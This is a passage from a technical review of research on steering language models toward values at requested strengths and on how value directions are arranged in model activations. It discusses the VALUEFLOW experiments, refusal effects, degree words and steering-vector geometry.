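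Accuracy rose most where the default prompt had done unusually badly. Accuracy for race rose from 42.8% to 52.5% with Phi-4 and from 48.9% to 60.4% with GLM-4, and accuracy for religion rose from 44.5% to 57.4% with Phi-4. The profiles may have helped mainly by giving these models information other than a label they handled poorly.

Kim and colleagues also compare the profiles with the method from *Modular Pluralism*, in which a model draws on comments from smaller models trained on different communities' writing. That method scored 39.3% to 47.7%, below even the default prompt. In its original tests, it raised ChatGPT's accuracy on OpinionQA from 53.1% to 56.4%, so the new test may not have suited it. Results are also hard to compare across papers. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) leaves the method out of its OpinionQA comparison because the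 original paper doesn't specify the test set.

### The missing comparison

Kim and colleagues report that the gains are statistically significant and hold across a range of sampling temperatures, which control how random a model's output is. So the profiles probably help. But they contain information from a group's own survey answers that the default prompt lacks, including which values the group supports or opposes and how relevant each value is to its answers. Any of this information could improve the predictions even if the strength scores added nothing.

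Kim and colleagues don't compare these profiles with ones that keep stance but drop strength, so the gain can't be attributed to strength.

A better version would replace each answer's strength score with +1 or −1 before averaging. In the example about poor families, the scores of +6, +1 and −4 would become +1, +1 and −1, and the average would be 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.6. The profile would still contain graded numbers, but they would depend on how many people chose supporting answers, not on how strongly those answers support the value. The simplest version would replace the numbers in the finished profile with "supports" and "opposes", but this would also remove information about how many people in the group support a value.

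If these profiles predicted the answers as well as the originals, the strength scores would be unnecessary for this task. If the originals did better, the categories where they did so would show where strength matters. Accuracy on the most common answer may be too coarse to detect the difference, since it treats a group that is 51% in favour the same as one that is 90% in favour. Comparing the model's predicted shares for every answer with the group's actual shares would be more sensitive.

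## Asking models for stronger or weaker values

VALUEFLOW's main experiment tests whether language models can express a value at a requested strength. Kim and colleagues told ten models to answer questions as someone who values or rejects something, slightly or strongly, and scored the replies by ranking them against reference texts. The scores measure only the replies, so they are indirect evidence about whether the models represent a value's strength.

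### The experiment and its measure

The 500 questions came from five collections of survey items and moral dilemmas, with 100 from each. In one question, the model can donate a large sum to charity, but only by giving up a luxury it has been saving for. The 32 values were twelve of Schwartz's, six moral foundations, Ross's seven duties and seven groups of rights. Each value had four targets: strongly reject (−2), slightly reject (−1), slightly value (+1) and strongly value (+2).

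Kim and colleagues set these targets with two kinds of prompt. In the description prompt, they tell the model that it is, for example, a person who "weakly values" the welfare of people close to them. The paper gives the wording as "slightly", but its sample prompt uses "weakly". In the user-text prompt, they give the model three short texts that a user has supposedly written or agreed with, and ask it to infer the user's values and their intensity before answering. These texts come from VIDB. Those that score above 7 represent +2 and those that score between 3 and 7 represent +1, with matching ranges below zero. For example, "reporting a cheater in college" scores +4.1 for the duty of justice, so it represents slight support.

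The outcome is the steering gain:

Δ = s(steered) − s(default)

Here s is a reply's strength score, and the default reply is the one the model gives to the question alone. Suppose a model's default reply to the charity question scores +3 for benevolence. The gain is +4 if its reply scores +7 when the prompt asks for strong benevolence, and −5 if its reply scores −2 when the prompt asks it to strongly reject benevolence.

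A misplaced zero doesn't affect the gain, because it shifts both scores equally, but uneven spacing can still distort it.

The gain measures how far a prompt moves a model's score, not how strong the reply is. A prompt that raises the score from +7 to +9 produces a smaller gain than one that raises it from 0 to +5, but a stronger reply. The gain also doesn't show whether the reply hit its target, which the formal definition of steerability requires. This could be checked for the user-text prompts, because their targets are ranges of scores, but Kim and colleagues don't report how often replies scored within the target range.

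The ten models came out between December 2024 and August 2025, so all of them were more than a year old by October 2026. Newer models may respond differently.

### Which models and values moved

Kim and colleagues sort the models into three groups by how far the prompts moved them:

| Response to steering | Models |
|---|---|
| Weak | Phi-4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Moderate | Qwen3 32B, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss-20b, Mistral Small 3.1 |
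| Strong | Grok 4, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4 32B |

In the moderate group, replies shifted clearly for positive targets and less for negative ones. In the strong group, replies shifted far in both directions, even against benevolence and universalism. Phi-4 and Claude barely shifted on those two values when told to reject them strongly. The user-text prompts reduced the largest shifts but didn't change the order of the models.

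Gemma 3 27B also judged every reply. When a prompt asks Gemma for strong benevolence, it writes what it treats as strongly benevolent text and then ranks that text itself, which could exaggerate its place in the strong group. Kim and colleagues found only modest differences when they replaced the judge, but they tested this on default replies, not steered ones.

The effect of prompting varied as much between values as between models. Conformity hardly changed in either direction. Hedonism and most of the rights rose with prompts for a stronger value but fell little with prompts for a weaker one. Many of Schwartz's values and Ross's duties moved in both directions. Security mostly moved down, because the models' default replies already supported it strongly. A default reply that scores +7 can rise by at most 3 points, however well the model follows the instruction.

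This ceiling can't explain why Phi-4's and Claude's scores barely fell when the models were prompted against benevolence. If their default replies were already benevolent, the scores had far more room to fall than to rise. Something else must have kept them up, such as refusals, compromises or a poor match between the question and the value.

The gains were about the same for questions closely related to a value and questions that had little to do with it. Kim and colleagues suggest that models often make up reasons that fit the requested value, even when the question offers little basis for them. The similar gains suggest that the replies depended heavily on the instruction and less on how relevant the value was to the situation.

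Kim and colleagues also ran a smaller test of Gemma, Mistral and Qwen3 in Arabic, Chinese and Korean, using a new reference database for each language built from web text. The three models separated positive from negative targets for benevolence, power and achievement, with roughly symmetrical shifts. The symmetry may reflect the choice of models, since all three also responded at least moderately in English.

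### Refusals and compromises

Models refused most often when the target was −2 and rarely when it was positive. Claude and gpt-oss refused relatively often, while Grok 4 was among the models that refused least. For universalism and benevolence, Claude's refusal rate was more than 20% above the other models' rates, while Phi-4's stayed among the lowest. Refusals may therefore explain much of Claude's resistance to negative steering, but they can't explain Phi-4's.

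The sample replies to the charity question suggest that the models instead responded in different ways when told that they strongly reject the well-being of people close to them. Claude declined the role because it "could normalize harmful attitudes toward loved ones". Phi-4 answered the question but proposed splitting the money between the charity and the luxury. Gemini, Grok and several others kept the luxury.

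Qwen3's answer was to give the money to charity because this would go against the interests of the people it cares about. The answer is odd but consistent with the prompt, which covers close relationships and not strangers. A judge might still count the donation as benevolent and conclude that steering had failed.

Refusals also distort the averages, because a refusal that defends kindness to loved ones may score as support for benevolence. Suppose one model complies 70% of the time, with replies that score −5, and refuses the rest of the time, with replies that score +5. Its average is −2, the same as that of a model that always gives a mildly unkind answer scoring −2, but only the second model has produced mild opposition. Kim and colleagues measure refusals separately but don't report gains with refusals excluded, so some apparently moderate shifts may be mixtures of strong compliance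 and refusal.

### Fading over a conversation

Kim and colleagues tested whether a requested strength lasts by holding 100-question conversations with Gemma 3 and Qwen3. They told the models to strongly support or strongly reject benevolence before the first question and never repeated the instruction. They ran each condition 50 times, with the questions in a new order each time.

In both conditions the scores drifted towards neutral, slightly faster after the negative instruction. The faster fading could mean that negative instructions have a less lasting effect on models, but it could also result from the starting scores. Suppose a model's ordinary replies score +2, and the instruction moves them to +6 or −6. Once half of each effect has faded, the scores are +4 and −2. The negative score has moved four points and the positive one two, although both instructions have lost the same share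 of their effect. Kim and colleagues don't report an unsteered conversation of the same length, which would help separate these explanations.

The fading suggests that the models didn't keep the requested strength constant. It doesn't show whether they represented that strength, since an internal measure of it could fade along with the replies.

### How stable the default is

Every steering gain is measured against a model's default reply, so it matters whether the model's default values are stable. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave each of 106 models 150,000 queries across 625 scenarios and converted the answers into scores for Schwartz's ten original values. They treat a model's profile as a distribution with a centre and a spread, because a single average would hide how much the answers vary.

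The study compared these profiles with those of about 95,000 people from the World Values Survey. The models clustered tightly near the edge of the human range or beyond it. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less than the least varied national group. About 92% of the squared distance between models and people came from a difference in their averages, and the rest came from a difference in spread.

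Zhang, Chen and colleagues report that models' answers vary when a question is repeated or reworded, but that they vary around a centre that is hard to move. Their evidence for the variation comes partly from a task in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 chose an emoji for a tweet. More than half of the questions got inconsistent answers over five runs, even at a low sampling temperature. Choosing an emoji is subjective, but it is weak evidence about values.

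Comparing the spread of a model's answers with the spread of a country's also needs care, because the model's answers all come from one system and the country's come from many different people. One person who answered the survey hundreds of times might, like the model, vary less than the whole country.

A stable centre supports VALUEFLOW's approach, since averaging over many questions should give a usable default. It would also fit the weak response to some negative targets. But the profiles, like questionnaire answers, show which values a model favours, not how strongly a reply expresses them.

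### Several values at once

People rarely hold only one value, so Kim and colleagues also asked for two values together, with both strong, one strong and one weak, or both strongly rejected. For similar values, such as benevolence and universalism, the effects were roughly additive. When the prompt asked for more of one value than the other, the replies shifted in about the requested proportion, and swapping the two targets reversed the shift.

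Additivity is hard to establish for similar values, because a reply that supports one often supports the other. Suppose asking for benevolence alone raises benevolence by 4 points and universalism by 2, while asking for universalism alone raises universalism by 4 and benevolence by 2. If the effects add, asking for both should raise each score by 6. If it raised each by only 4, the shifts would still be balanced, but the effects would not have added. The published plots show only joint prompts, so they support the claim about proportion better than the claim about addition.

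The models made trade-offs between opposed values. When they were prompted to strongly reject both conformity and hedonism, one score fell sharply while the other fell less or rose slightly. Schwartz's circle predicts some of this, since rejecting conformity often means following one's own desires. There may also be no sensible way to reject both in a short answer to a single question.

With five values, the targets were always one +2, two +1s, one −1 and one −2, in different orders. The value with the +2 target largely determined the result. Negative targets mostly weakened a value without reversing it. When universalism had the +2 and benevolence the −2, benevolence ended up near neutral. Conformity could fall even when its target was positive if universalism was dominant.

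Part of this dominance may come from the questions. In one example, the prompt describes a person who strongly values pleasure, strongly rejects excitement, weakly rejects independence, and weakly values both success and control. The question is again whether to give up a luxury for charity. The answer in all six published replies is to keep the luxury, the obvious choice for someone who values pleasure. A model has little chance to express a dislike of excitement when answering this question, so a low score for that target doesn't necessarily mean the model ignored it.

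Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, found similar interference between qualities of style. They asked three models for one quality at five levels, from absent (0) to maximal (4), and then for two qualities at once. GPT-4.1 compared the texts in pairs, and the team calculated the rank correlation between the requested and judged orders. The table gives the results for stories. In the columns for two qualities, the level of the second stays fixed while the first varies.

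| Model | Humour alone | Humour with persuasiveness | Clarity alone | Clarity with politeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.45 | −0.01 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.74 |

Adding a second quality nearly always reduced control, but by very different amounts. Qwen3 lost almost no control over humour, while Gemma lost most of its control over clarity. The paper's title is therefore too strong for Qwen3, at least on this task.

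Labroo and colleagues say that their conclusions don't depend on whether models represent humour and persuasiveness in overlapping ways. A model could represent the two qualities separately and still fail to combine them in one text, and a model whose representations overlap could still follow both instructions well. How well a model combines the qualities therefore doesn't show whether its representations overlap. The same applies to the trade-offs between values.

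### Steering a value through its parts

If benevolence consists of caring and dependability, asking for those two should have about the same effect as asking for benevolence. Kim and colleagues tested this for four values. For benevolence and conformity, they used the narrower values below them in the tree. For face and humility, which have no narrower values, they used other values from Schwartz's theory. The table gives the average scores of the replies, not gains.

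| Target value | Parts | Negative target, through parts | Negative target, direct | Positive target, through parts | Positive target, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | Caring, dependability | −3.7 | −3.3 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Conformity | Rules, interpersonal | −1.7 | 4.7 | 7.5 | 7.1 |
| Face | Power, security | 3.9 | 5.1 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Humility | Conformity, benevolence | 4.0 | 2.5 | 5.9 | 6.7 |

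The two methods agree closely for benevolence and for most of the positive targets. This may be because the definition of benevolence already covers caring for people and being dependable, so the two prompts ask for much the same thing. The agreement doesn't show that the model organises the values in a tree.

Conformity is the exception. Asking models directly to reject it left the average at 4.7, still well on the supportive side. Asking them to reject its two parts, following rules and avoiding upsetting others, lowered the average to −1.7. The distance between the negative and positive targets was 2.4 points with the direct prompt and 9.2 points with prompts about the two parts.

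The models could therefore write replies that opposed conformity, but the direct prompt didn't get them to. The narrower prompts may have worked because they named more concrete things to reject, or because they contained two rejections instead of one, which may have added emphasis. Stating the direct rejection twice in different words would test the second explanation. A small steering gain can reflect the wording of a prompt, so it is poor evidence that a model lacks a representation of weak or negative strength.

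Negative prompts about a value's parts didn't always lower the score more than direct ones. For humility, the direct negative prompt lowered the average to 2.5, while the prompt about conformity and benevolence lowered it only to 4.0. In five of the eight negative conditions, the replies still supported the value on average.

### Following the word or grading the value

We would expect a larger gain for "strongly values" than for "slightly values" from a model with a graded representation of the value, but also from a model that has learned to write more emphatic text after "strongly". Kim and colleagues use only two levels on each side of neutral, so within each stance they can test only whether those two levels come out in the right order. Their design can't show whether a model has a fine scale or just two settings.

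Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, tested ten words of degree, such as "slightly", "considerably" and "drastically". Tabach told Claude Haiku 4.5 that architects should spend that much more time on innovation, and asked it what percentage of their time to allocate to it. The ten words produced only five different median answers. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all led to 50%. "Moderately" led to 45%, less than the weaker words, and both "drastically" and "dramatically" led to 70%.

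The rank correlation between the words' expected strength and Haiku's answers was 0.845. This doesn't show that Haiku did more than separate weak words from strong ones, because a model that gave one number for the five weakest words and a higher number for the five strongest would reach 0.88. Haiku's answers to the stronger words did vary, however.

When the prompt also stated the current allocation, the effect of the words depended on how much room was left to increase it. Starting from 0% or 5%, the stronger words led to allocations about 40 percentage points higher than the weaker ones. Starting from 75%, all ten words led to 80%. Starting from 89%, the weaker words still produced small increases, but with "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly", the model replied without changing the allocation in all 30 runs. "Drastically" usually raised it to about 91%.

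Tabach also reports that the starting allocation explained about ten times as much of the variation in the answers as the word did. That comparison overstates how unstable the words' effects are. The starting points ran from 0% to 89%, so the final allocation would depend mostly on them even if "slightly" always added 5 points and "drastically" always added 20. The convergence at 75% is better evidence that the words lose their separate effects.

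The same thing could happen with values. If a model's default reply already supports security strongly, "slightly" and "strongly" may lead to nearly identical replies, even if the model distinguishes the two words elsewhere. Tabach tested one model on one task and didn't compare it with people, who might also treat "slightly" and "somewhat" as equivalent. Tabach also didn't test an instruction without a word of degree, so 50% may just be Haiku's usual response to a request for more.

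Labroo and colleagues provide stronger evidence of graded control, because their five levels all specify how much of one quality is present. A model that could only distinguish level 0 from the rest would have a rank correlation of about 0.71 if the judge rated the other four texts as ties, and 0.5 on average if the judge ordered them at random. Gemma and Qwen3 scored above 0.9 for humour in stories, so they must also have distinguished among the levels above 0. A similar test with five levels of support for benevolence, all above neutral, would be more informative than VALUEFLOW's four targets.

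A model can put the requested levels in the right order and still space them poorly. In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 8B instructions such as "formality: 2/7" and had GPT-5-mini rate the results from 1 to 7. Raising the requested level by one point raised the rating by only 0.32 points on average, so going from the lowest level to the highest raised it by about 1.9 points, compared with 6 for a perfectly calibrated model. GPT-5-mini agreed only moderately with human raters, so errors in its ratings may explain some of the shortfall.

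They then tried a method that doesn't ask the model for a degree at all. The model calculates the probability of each possible next token twice, once with the phrase "in a formal tone" in the prompt and once without it. The method multiplies the difference by a number λ:

log p(λ) = log p(without) + λ [log p(with) − log p(without)]

If the phrase raises a word's probability from 2% to 6%, setting λ to 1 gives 6%. Setting it to 2 triples the probability again, to 18%, before the method rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Setting it to 0.5 gives about 3.5%.

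This raised the average slope from 0.32 to 0.61. The size of the gain depends on how the settings from 1 to 7 map to λ, and the effect levelled off when λ reached about 3.3. Still, the experiment shows that graded text doesn't require a graded instruction, because the prompt mentions only a formal tone and a calculation outside the model sets the degree.

Researchers could reduce the influence of degree words such as "slightly" and "strongly" by describing actions instead. A prompt might describe someone who gives away 1%, 10% or 50% of their income, and then ask an unrelated question about helping a neighbour. If the answers were judged more benevolent as the share given away rose, the model would have had to use the content of the description.

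VALUEFLOW's user-text prompts come close to this, because their examples show the strength and the instruction doesn't name a level. They produced smaller shifts than the prompts with degree words, so part of those prompts' effect may have come from the words themselves. But the user-text prompts also changed the task. In the sample replies for the strongest negative target, five of the ten models discussed what the user would probably do instead of answering as the user. The gpt-oss reply first puts the charity first, then predicts that the user would skip the donation. Such replies could weaken the measured effect even if the model had interpreted the strength of the examples correctly.

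## How value directions are arranged inside models

Researchers can also compute a vector for each value from a model's activations and compare the vectors. If the vectors for benevolence and universalism point in similar directions while those for benevolence and power don't, the model's arrangement of values resembles Schwartz's circle. HiVES learned its arrangement from value labels, but nobody trained ordinary language models to reproduce the circle, so any resemblance in them would have to come from their training text.

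### From arguments to value vectors

In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) tested Schwartz's nineteen narrower values and a twentieth, objectivity, which other researchers had added as a branch of universalism. Each of the 26,428 items in their dataset contains a question, an answer that expresses one value, and an answer meant to be neutral towards it.

About 97% of the items come from a collection of 9,324 arguments that people had labelled with values. The team turned each argument's conclusion into a question, used its premise as the value answer, and had a language model write the neutral answer. For example, an argument might be that schools should serve free meals because no child should go hungry. The question would be whether schools should serve them, the value answer would be that no child should go hungry, and the neutral answer might be that the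 meals cost too much.

The simplest method in the study, contrastive activation addition (CAA), uses the difference of averages described earlier:

v = average of [h(value answer) − h(neutral answer)]

Here h is the activation at one layer after the model has read the question and an answer. The team drew 200 items for each value and kept 10% for testing.

They then centred the vectors by subtracting the average of all twenty from each one, and rescaled the results to length one. Centring removes whatever the vectors have in common, such as the difference between endorsing a proposal and raising problems with it. Suppose there were only two values, with vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8. Subtracting their average, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. So a negative cosine after centring means that two values differ from the average in opposite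 ways, even though their original vectors may point in much the same direction.

Centring could also remove information about intensity if the value answers generally express more conviction than the neutral ones. Rescaling then discards the length of the centred vectors.

### Comparing the vectors with the circle

Abootorabi and colleagues place the twenty values at equal steps of 18° around the circle. If two values are d steps apart by the shorter route, their expected cosine is

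T = cos(18° × d)

The table gives three examples for caring.

| Value | Steps from caring | Angle | Expected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism–concern | 1 | 18° | 0.95 |
| Tradition | 5 | 90° | 0 |
| Power–dominance | 10 | 180° | −1 |

The equal steps are a simplification, and they give more of the circle to values with more subdivisions. Universalism has four narrower values here and takes up 72°, while hedonism has none and takes up 18°.

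For each of the 190 possible pairs among the twenty values, the team calculated the cosine of the two vectors and compared it with the expected cosine. They also tested whether the vectors followed a hierarchy in which pairs from the same value are closest, followed by pairs from the same broad group, pairs with no clear relation, and pairs from opposing groups.

They compared seven ways of obtaining a vector. Four start from the model's activations for the two kinds of answer. The best of these, sparse activation steering (SAS), first uses a separate network to break the activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The other three methods, BiPO, OPT and COLD-Steer, derive a vector from a training objective that rewards the model for giving the value answer.

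The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B before and after instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests. The last column shows how much adding the vector raised the base model's rate of choosing the value answer over the neutral one, in percentage points.

| Method | Circle, base | Circle, tuned | Hierarchy, base | Hierarchy, tuned | Steering gain, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
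| SAS | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 10.0 |
| CAA | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 11.7 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 9.4 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 9.7 |
| BiPO | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 8.9 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 9.6 |
| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | −0.06 | 0.00 | −0.03 | 5.5 |
| Average activations, no steering | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.15 | – |

The vectors from activations partly match the circle, while those from output-based training barely match it. But the output-based methods OPT and BiPO steer Qwen about as well as most of the activation-based methods. Abootorabi and colleagues explain that any vector that changes the answer satisfies an output-based method, whether or not it reflects how the model represents the value. A vector may therefore steer the model well without being a good measure of the value.

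The steering results vary more between methods in Llama 3.1 8B, the other main test model. Three of the activation-based methods gained 17.6 to 19.9 points there, while ODESteer and the output-based methods gained 6.0 to 7.5.

### How much a correlation of 0.51 means

A model could produce a correlation of 0.51 without representing opposition between values. If neighbouring values had similar vectors and all other pairs were equally dissimilar, caring would be no closer to tradition than to power–dominance, but the rank correlation with the circle would still be 0.53.

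Abootorabi and colleagues report that the probability of a correlation this high arising by chance is below 10⁻¹³. That calculation treats the 190 cosines as independent, although they come from only twenty vectors. A better test would shuffle the values around the circle many times and count how often a random order fits just as well. Yeste and Rosso made a similar comparison with a random order for their classifier.

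The study also reports a "linear correlation" of 0.51 for SAS on the base model and 0.33 on the tuned one. This measures whether the cosines between values rise in proportion to the expected ones, for instance whether caring is about as similar to universalism–concern as the circle predicts. It does not show that the vectors represent a value's strength in a text on an even scale, since each value has a single vector of length one and none of the texts has a strength score.

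Larger models matched the circle more closely. With CAA, the rank correlation rose from 0.25 for the smallest Qwen3.5 model (0.8 billion parameters) to 0.46 for the 9-billion-parameter one. Comparisons between model families are less certain because the study reports two figures for CAA on Llama 3.1 8B. Its comparison of models gives 0.37, which is below the Qwen3.5-9B result, but its comparison of methods gives 0.50, which is above it.

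### New samples, new wording and overlapping labels

To check that the result didn't depend on particular texts, Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the analysis with 200 different items for each value, and again after a language model paraphrased all the questions and answers. On the base Qwen model, CAA scored 0.44 with the new items and 0.46 with the paraphrases, while SAS scored 0.45 and 0.44. The output-based methods scored between −0.09 and 0.08.

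Wording therefore doesn't explain the difference between the two kinds of method. But ODESteer rose from 0.27 to 0.43 with the paraphrases, so small differences between individual methods may not mean much.

Overlapping labels are a more serious concern. Many arguments express several values, and each argument supplies about 2.7 items on average. If people often labeled the same arguments with both caring and universalism–concern, the two vectors would come partly from the same texts and would be similar even if the model did not relate the two values.

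The team tested this by choosing single-label arguments where possible, so about half of the items had only one label. The correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.31 for SAS and from 0.46 to 0.32 for CAA. Abootorabi and colleagues attribute part of the fall to the different mix of texts, because the correlation for the average activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12. But those averages come from the same overlapping texts, so overlap would have raised their correlation too. The lower SAS and CAA correlations are probably closer to the model's own contribution, but may still be slightly too high.

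### Steering one value and testing another

If the arrangement of the vectors affects behaviour, steering a model towards caring should also make it choose answers about universalism–concern more often and answers about power–dominance less often. Abootorabi and colleagues tested all 380 ordered pairs of values by steering towards the first and measuring the change in accuracy on the second. Accuracy is the share of test items on which the model chooses the value answer.

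Some steering vectors have larger effects overall, and some values are easier to raise, so the team subtracted each vector's average effect and each tested value's average change. Suppose steering towards caring raises universalism–concern by 8 points, power–dominance by 2 and all tested values by 5 on average. Subtracting only the vector's average effect gives centred effects of +3 and −3. The centred effect on power–dominance is negative even though the value rose, because it rose less than average. The study's claim that steering suppresses opposing values would therefore also need support from the changes before centring.

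The centred effects are still evidence about the circle. The team averaged them at each of the ten possible distances between values and checked whether the averages fell with distance. A perfect decline would score 1. The activation-based methods scored 0.33 to 0.83 on Qwen and 0.43 to 0.99 on Llama. The output-based methods scored 0.08 to 0.20 on Qwen and below zero on Llama.

With only ten distances, a score of 0.33 could easily be due to chance. Scores above 0.8 are hard to explain by chance, and they require the decline to continue beyond the nearest neighbours, so they are better evidence for the circle than the cosines alone. Overlap could still contribute to these scores, because a test item for one value may come from an argument that helped build the vector for another.

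Across the seven methods and two models, this kind of transfer correlated with how well the vectors matched the circle (rank correlation 0.84) and how well they steered towards their own value (0.78). With fourteen data points, that difference is too small to show that the match to the circle is the better predictor.

These tests also measure how often a model chooses an answer that expresses a value, not how strongly the answer expresses it.

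### A scale without a negative end

Subtracting neutral answers gives a vector that runs from texts that don't express a value to texts that do. A signed scale like VIDB's must also place opposition below neutral, but Abootorabi and colleagues didn't collect texts that oppose each value.

The answer that hungry children should fend for themselves opposes caring. Its projection onto the caring vector might be lower than that of a neutral answer about cost, but it might also be higher, because it is about children's welfare and the neutral answer isn't. If it were higher, the vector would be measuring how relevant an answer is to caring, and the strongest opposition could look like support. Subtracting the vector from a model's activations might likewise make its replies indifferent to caring rather than hostile to it.

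Some of the neutral answers are less neutral than others. The language model wrote them using six strategies, such as challenging the cost of a proposal, pointing to side effects, or arguing that existing institutions already solve the problem. One strategy disputes whether the value-based premise is valid or relevant, which comes closer to opposing the value. The team judged 89 of 100 sampled answers valid. Most of the other 11 expressed the value or differed too little from the value answer.

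Researchers could test whether each vector is a signed scale by projecting new opposing, neutral and supporting texts onto it. If it is, the projections should increase in that order, and neutral texts should have roughly the same projection whatever their topic.

### Hierarchies of places, people and organisms

The hierarchy correlations for values are modest, but models may represent other hierarchies more clearly. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. In one hierarchy, Japan is part of Eastern Asia, which is part of Asia.

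For each level, they approximated how the model gets from a child, such as Osaka, to its parent, Japan, with a linear function:

R(s) = Ws + b

Here s is the child's activation, W is a matrix and b is a constant vector. Approximately inverting the function gives a vector for "part of Japan" in the space of child activations. The predicted parent for a new place is the one whose vector has the largest dot product with the place's activation.

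They tested this on branches of the hierarchy left out of training. For instance, they trained on places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on places in Asia and Africa. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy ranged from 52% for research topics to 93% for organisations. Averaging the activations of a parent's known children gave an accuracy of only 29% to 47%. Value vectors also come from simple averages, so a more elaborate method might find more of the value hierarchy.

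The vectors also affected the model's answers. Sakata and colleagues replaced one parent's vector with another's, for example by subtracting "part of France" from the activation for Paris and adding "part of Germany". In Llama 3.1 8B, this made the new parent more probable than the old one in 35% to 67% of cases, depending on the type of hierarchy.

The levels don't always form a consistent tree. The method placed the Chinese city of Leping in India at one level but in Eastern Asia at the next. It classified the dolphin correctly as a cetacean, but then as a fish. Each level has its own vectors, and the method doesn't force them to be consistent. Vectors for caring and benevolence could conflict in the same way.

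This evidence concerns only direction. Every concept vector has length one, and doubling a child's activation doubles all its dot products, so the same parent still has the largest one. The hierarchies also involve no degrees, since Osaka is neither more nor less part of Japan than Tokyo.

### Moral foundations in fourteen models

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring degree in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* because they use projection. They studied seven base models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and their instruction-tuned versions. For each of five moral foundations, they averaged the activations for about 200 short scenes involving the foundation and subtracted the average for breaches of ordinary social conventions. They then projected Reddit posts onto the resulting vectors.

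In all seven base models, posts that people had labelled with a foundation tended to have higher projections on that foundation's vector than non-moral posts, but the two groups overlapped a good deal. In Qwen2.5-7B, which separated them best, a random labelled post had a higher projection than a random non-moral one 66% of the time, averaged over the foundations. This figure may be slightly high, because Yu and colleagues used the layer where these same posts were furthest apart.

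But this test compares only groups of posts. It doesn't check the order of posts within a group, because the labels record which foundation a post involves but not how strongly, and the team kept only posts with a single, high-confidence label.

Their analysis also shows why a projection is hard to interpret on its own. Activations grow longer in later layers, so the same projection can represent a large difference in one layer and a small one in another. The team therefore divided the distance between the groups by the spread within them. In some layers, labelled posts projected lower than non-moral ones. Averaged over the foundations, this happened in 33% of cases in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but in only 4% after instruction tuning.

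Instruction tuning made care easier to separate in Llama 3.1 8B and sanctity easier to separate in Mistral 7B, but made all five foundations harder to separate in Qwen2.5-7B. Abootorabi and colleagues found a weaker match with Schwartz's circle after instruction tuning, but they tested this only on a Qwen model, so it may not occur in other model families.

The steering results are more relevant to how strongly a value applies. Yu and colleagues added seven amounts of each vector, including zero and negative amounts, and had the models answer a moral questionnaire on a five-point scale. They scored the answers with probability-weighted ratings, like those Licht and colleagues tested. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the scores rose almost linearly with the amount added.

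This shows that the vectors can change the models' answers gradually in both directions. But the team chose the layer for each model partly by how well it produced such a response, and almost any smooth response looks straight over a small enough range. Like other questionnaires, this one measures how important a foundation is, not how strongly a text expresses it.

### Which foundations belong together

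Yu and colleagues didn't find the division that Moral Foundations Theory makes between concerns about individuals (care and fairness) and concerns that bind groups together (loyalty, authority and sanctity). Fairness was closer to authority than to care in twelve of the fourteen models, and sanctity was usually far from the other foundations. Loyalty and authority were close together in all fourteen.

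Abootorabi and colleagues report some support for a version of the division that splits fairness into equality and proportionality. It groups equality with care, and proportionality with loyalty, authority and purity. With the activation-based methods, the average cosine was 0.04 to 0.10 higher within the two groups than between them. But six of the seven within-group pairs come from the larger group, so similarity among proportionality, loyalty and authority could account for most of the difference even if care and equality weren't close. That would fit Yu and colleagues' finding that fairness, loyalty and authority tend to lie near one another.

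In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) also found no evidence of the division. Reblitz-Richardson trained a yes/no probe for each of six foundations, including liberty, on three models from the research institute Ai2. The training data for each probe was 32 pairs of sentences, each pairing a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic.

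The test of the division was too weak to settle the question. Six foundations can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match with the theory would occur by chance one time in ten. The theory's grouping never ranked above fourth of the ten in the main test model. Care and sanctity, which the theory puts in different groups, appeared together most consistently.

### What the foundation vectors share

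The six probe vectors were distinct but pointed partly in the same direction. Their average cosine similarity was 0.26 in one middle layer of the main model. Reblitz-Richardson tested six non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic, in the same way, and their average was about 0.01 across the layers. The shared part of the moral vectors may represent morality, or it may represent emotion, because moral sentences tend to be more emotional than neutral ones. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the study didn't test this alternative.

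The choice of neutral text also affects how similar the vectors appear. When Reblitz-Richardson used one shared set of neutral sentences for all six non-moral concepts, instead of a matched sentence for each example, the average cosine between their vectors rose to 0.53. Unrelated concepts can therefore appear related just because their vectors start from the same neutral texts. Yu and colleagues use one set of conventional scenes for all five foundations, so part of the similarity between the foundation vectors could come from those shared scenes. Centring would remove much of that part.

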